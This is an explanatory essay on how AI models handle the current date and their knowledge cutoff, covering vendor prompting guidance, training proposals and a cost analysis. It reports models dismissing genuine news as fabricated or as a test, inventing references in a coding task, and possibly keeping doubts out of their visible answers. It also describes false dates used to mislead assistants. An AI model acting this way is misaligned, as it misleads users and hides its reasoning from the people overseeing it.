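Contrary to most guides, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to "Drop the current date". It says the model already has the date in UTC, the world's reference time, so developers should add one only for special needs, such as a user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. Since a language model has no clock, OpenAI presumably inserts the date itself. *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post by dmarkin on OpenAI's forum, describes a system prompt that accompanies every API request and contains both the date and the knowledge cutoff. The format OpenAI publishes for its open gpt-oss models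 has a line for each.

A post written on OpenAI's behalf in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* says the company added a sentence stating the knowledge cutoff for an older model, GPT-4o mini, because without it the model could not identify where its knowledge ended and made more mistakes about the previous year. OpenAI could have documented the problem and left developers to add the sentence, but it wanted the model to work without their having to do so.

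The inserted text can itself be wrong. GPT-5.4's system prompt gave its cutoff as June 2024, although OpenAI documents it as 31 August 2025. The model repeated the earlier date and, according to dmarkin, declined to state later facts reliably. Another participant got it to give news up to June 2025 without search, so its training had covered events after the stated cutoff. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error from Gemini, accepting a false claim about itself because the claim was in its system prompt.

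Google's suggested wording focuses on search queries. Tabbit's *Google官方 结构化提示与Agent工作流* reproduces it for Gemini 3 Flash. It requires the model to use the supplied date and year when writing queries, then adds "Remember it is 2026 this year" and gives the cutoff as January 2025. An earlier version had 2025 in the same reminder. Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year, since a copied line would be wrong after New Year. The instruction should prevent searches for last year's news, but it doesn't address how the model interprets the pages it retrieves.

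Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* comes closer to addressing the dismissal of evidence. It warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs are fictional, the model "may revert to its training data". Google's remedy is to tell the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. A model with a 2025 cutoff can treat news from 2026 much like the claim about crabs, so the remedy might stop the model from disputing the news. But Google recommends the wording for material that isn't grounded in reality. A model that follows it may only be answering as if the text were true, as Gemini 3 Pro did for Kaufman, and will do the same with a false page just as readily.

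A model may accept a date but not apply it in the rest of its answer. In Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 began an answer in January 2026 by denying that 2027 was next year, even though it also gave the correct date. In the Stanford experiments, a year in the prompt usually changed the year a small model stated but not its verb tense, and the models that Zhang and Stadie tested had been given the date when they called genuine news fabricated. Stating the date therefore gets a model to give the right year much more reliably than it gets the model to accept the news.

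### Why search settled one case and not others

Search usually corrects the visible answer, as it did for most of the models that *BlindToChange* asked directly about recent deaths. It is unclear why one search made Gemini 3 concede to Karpathy, while Gemini 3 Pro kept treating its search results as fiction when Kaufman used it.

The model ran the search in both cases, so who ran it can't be the whole reason. It may explain why the headlines Karpathy pasted in had failed to convince the model, since he could have forged them. But once the search tool returned the same headlines, a forger would have needed to control the tool too. Kaufman had supplied no headlines for the search results to match. Suppose Karpathy's model gave the later year a 2% chance, and expected such a match 90% of the time if that year was right and 1% of the time if it was wrong. Bayes' rule then gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018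 + 0.0098), or about 65%, which is enough to favor the later year. These numbers are invented, but they show how rejected evidence can become useful when a second source confirms it.

The searches also had different purposes. Karpathy and the model were arguing about the year, so the model searched for evidence about the year. Kaufman asked about the news, which Gemini could answer without deciding whether the year was real.

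The order in which the model saw the evidence may also have mattered. At least one of Kaufman's prompts stated the date, and the model took this as a sign that it was being tested. It could then have seen each page that agreed with the date as part of the test. It is unknown whether Karpathy's prompt stated a date.

How a developer labels search results could also affect how much a model trusts them. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's gpt-oss format ranks the system message first, followed by the developer, the user, the model's own earlier output and, last, tool results, which include web pages. The ranking is meant for instructions, not for facts such as a page's date, but a model might learn to apply it to both. It could then believe an old date in the system message over any number of current pages. Google may label results differently, so this is only a possible explanation for Gemini's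 behavior.

The two cases may also differ less than they seem to, because Karpathy mainly reported what the model told him. It could have conceded while some doubt remained in its reasoning. An open denial stays in the conversation and affects later replies, but a doubt in the reasoning may not. OpenAI advises developers using gpt-oss to remove earlier reasoning once the model has answered, so the model has to arrive at the doubt again.

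An experiment could separate these causes by showing a model the same pages under eight conditions. The pages would come from either the user or the search tool, the system prompt would either include a date or omit it, and the question would concern either the year or ordinary news. Researchers would score the model's answer and reasoning separately.

A later correct answer doesn't show which remedy worked. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did and found that it no longer denied Maduro's capture. He thinks OpenAI had patched the problem. But more reports were available by then, and ChatGPT may have searched the web, as it did for the Tow Center two days later.

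### Training proposals

If models doubt late dates because every such date in training belonged to an invented scenario, the obvious remedy is to train them on real ones. Several months usually pass between the end of a model's training text and its release, so developers could take real search results from those months, mix in invented pages of similar quality, and reward the model for telling them apart. Without the invented pages, the model could learn to believe everything. Developers would also need to test the model on a still later month, because training on the real pages would teach it the events they describe.

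The Google DeepMind experiment comes closest to testing this. In it, copies of Gemini 3 Flash kept or lost their doubts about 2026 depending on whose responses they were trained on. The experiment did not measure whether the copies without doubts also accepted invented news from 2026.

The other two proposals come from the commenter on Kaufman's post who compared a model reading the news to someone back from months in a cave. One was to write a document about what it is like to be an AI model, like Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. The document would explain that the model's knowledge will at some point be months out of date, and that it should then expect surprising search results. Unlike the claim that a model is the newest in its family, this stays true for as long as people use the model.

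The commenter described no test, but the idea is plausible. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models by training them on documents, and the models mostly held to those facts when argued with. Training might implant a true statement about the model's own situation in the same way. The model might still fail to apply it to a page it is reading, since models often fail to use facts that they can state.

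The commenter's other idea was to train several versions of this material for different periods as LoRAs and switch to a new one each month. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Because r is small, the correction uses far fewer numbers than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

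A monthly correction could update the sense of the date in the model's weights, which a prompt may fail to override. But the developer would have to test a slightly different model every month, and anyone running a downloaded copy could miss the updates. The effect might also be narrow. Training OLMo 2 on shifted years changed the year it stated but mostly not its verb tense. The commenter says the idea took a couple of minutes to think of, and there is no sign that any developer has tried it.

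### Signs of change in late 2026

Some newer models are missing fewer months of events at release. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists release dates and cutoffs for 20 models. The gap between the two was about 13 months for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, but about five months for GPT-5.6 Sol and two for Claude Opus 5, both released in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model that was on Jozefiak's list by mid-September. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. By an outside estimate, Opus 5 has no more information about recent events than models with a January cutoff, which would make its gap about six months instead of two.

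Developers have also made models search more routinely. An unofficial copy of an OpenAI prompt, posted by elifuzz and not confirmed by OpenAI, requires the model to search for anything from after its August 2025 cutoff or from the few months before it. The margin allows for sparse training data from those last months.

There is less evidence that the models have become more likely to accept news as real. Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026, labelled a larger number of genuine passages as fabricated than any other model Zhang and Stadie tested. They asked the models directly about authenticity, which is not ordinary use, but the result shows that the tendency had not disappeared. In September, Tom's Guide got outdated answers from three assistants that could search, but did not report that any of them dismissed evidence.

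The scarcity of new cases is hard to interpret because users can't see most of the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers not to show gpt-oss's raw reasoning to users, since it has not trained that text to the same safety standards as the answers. The number of cases that users can notice is roughly

visible cases = open dismissals + private doubts × share of reasoning that users can read

Suppose 1,000 conversations about recent news contain 10 open dismissals and 50 private doubts. If users can read 60% of the reasoning, they can see 40 cases. If the company starts summarising the reasoning and the share falls to 10%, they can see only 15, though the model hasn't changed. Training a model to stop arguing would also reduce the visible cases if the model kept its doubts but left them out of the answer. Only a developer, or someone running an open model, can count the private doubts directly.

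### The costs of too much and too little doubt

Needless doubt wastes computation. Kaufman complained about the time and tokens Gemini used on imaginary scenarios. Tokens are the word fragments companies use to measure and bill text, and Google listed a price of $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Pro. If the reasoning counts as output, a thousand tokens of speculation add 1.2 cents to the cost of an answer, or $12,000 to the cost of a million answers.

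Errors in a user's work can do more harm. A model that has the year wrong may search for old pages, "correct" accurate dates in a document, or blame a computer's clock and leave the real fault unrepaired. The user in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* noticed the invented references only after clicking on them, and warned others to be careful when a coding agent offers to do anything besides coding.

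A model that accepts any stated date would be easy to mislead. A false date in a message could persuade an assistant that a confidential report is ready for publication or that a cancelled permission is still valid. Training can make a model more credulous, as it did with the small model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* Developers also lose some control when a company inserts the date for them. A developer who repeats a test to compare two models may want the date to stay the same. One forum thread on this problem is titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*.

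The right amount of doubt depends on who supplied the date and what the model is about to do. Let p be the chance that the stated date is false, A the cost of accepting a false date, and R the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting it is the better choice when

p × A < (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p < R ÷ (A + R)

If accepting a false date is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the model should accept any date that has less than a 4.8% chance of being false. It should therefore accept an operator's date that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, but not a stranger's claim that it is 2040. If accepting a false date is 5,000 times as harmful, the limit falls to 0.02%, and the model should check even the operator's date. With these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro should have accepted that it was 2026 when Kaufman asked who leads the Department of War, while an assistant about to publish a confidential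 report should first confirm the date with a second source.
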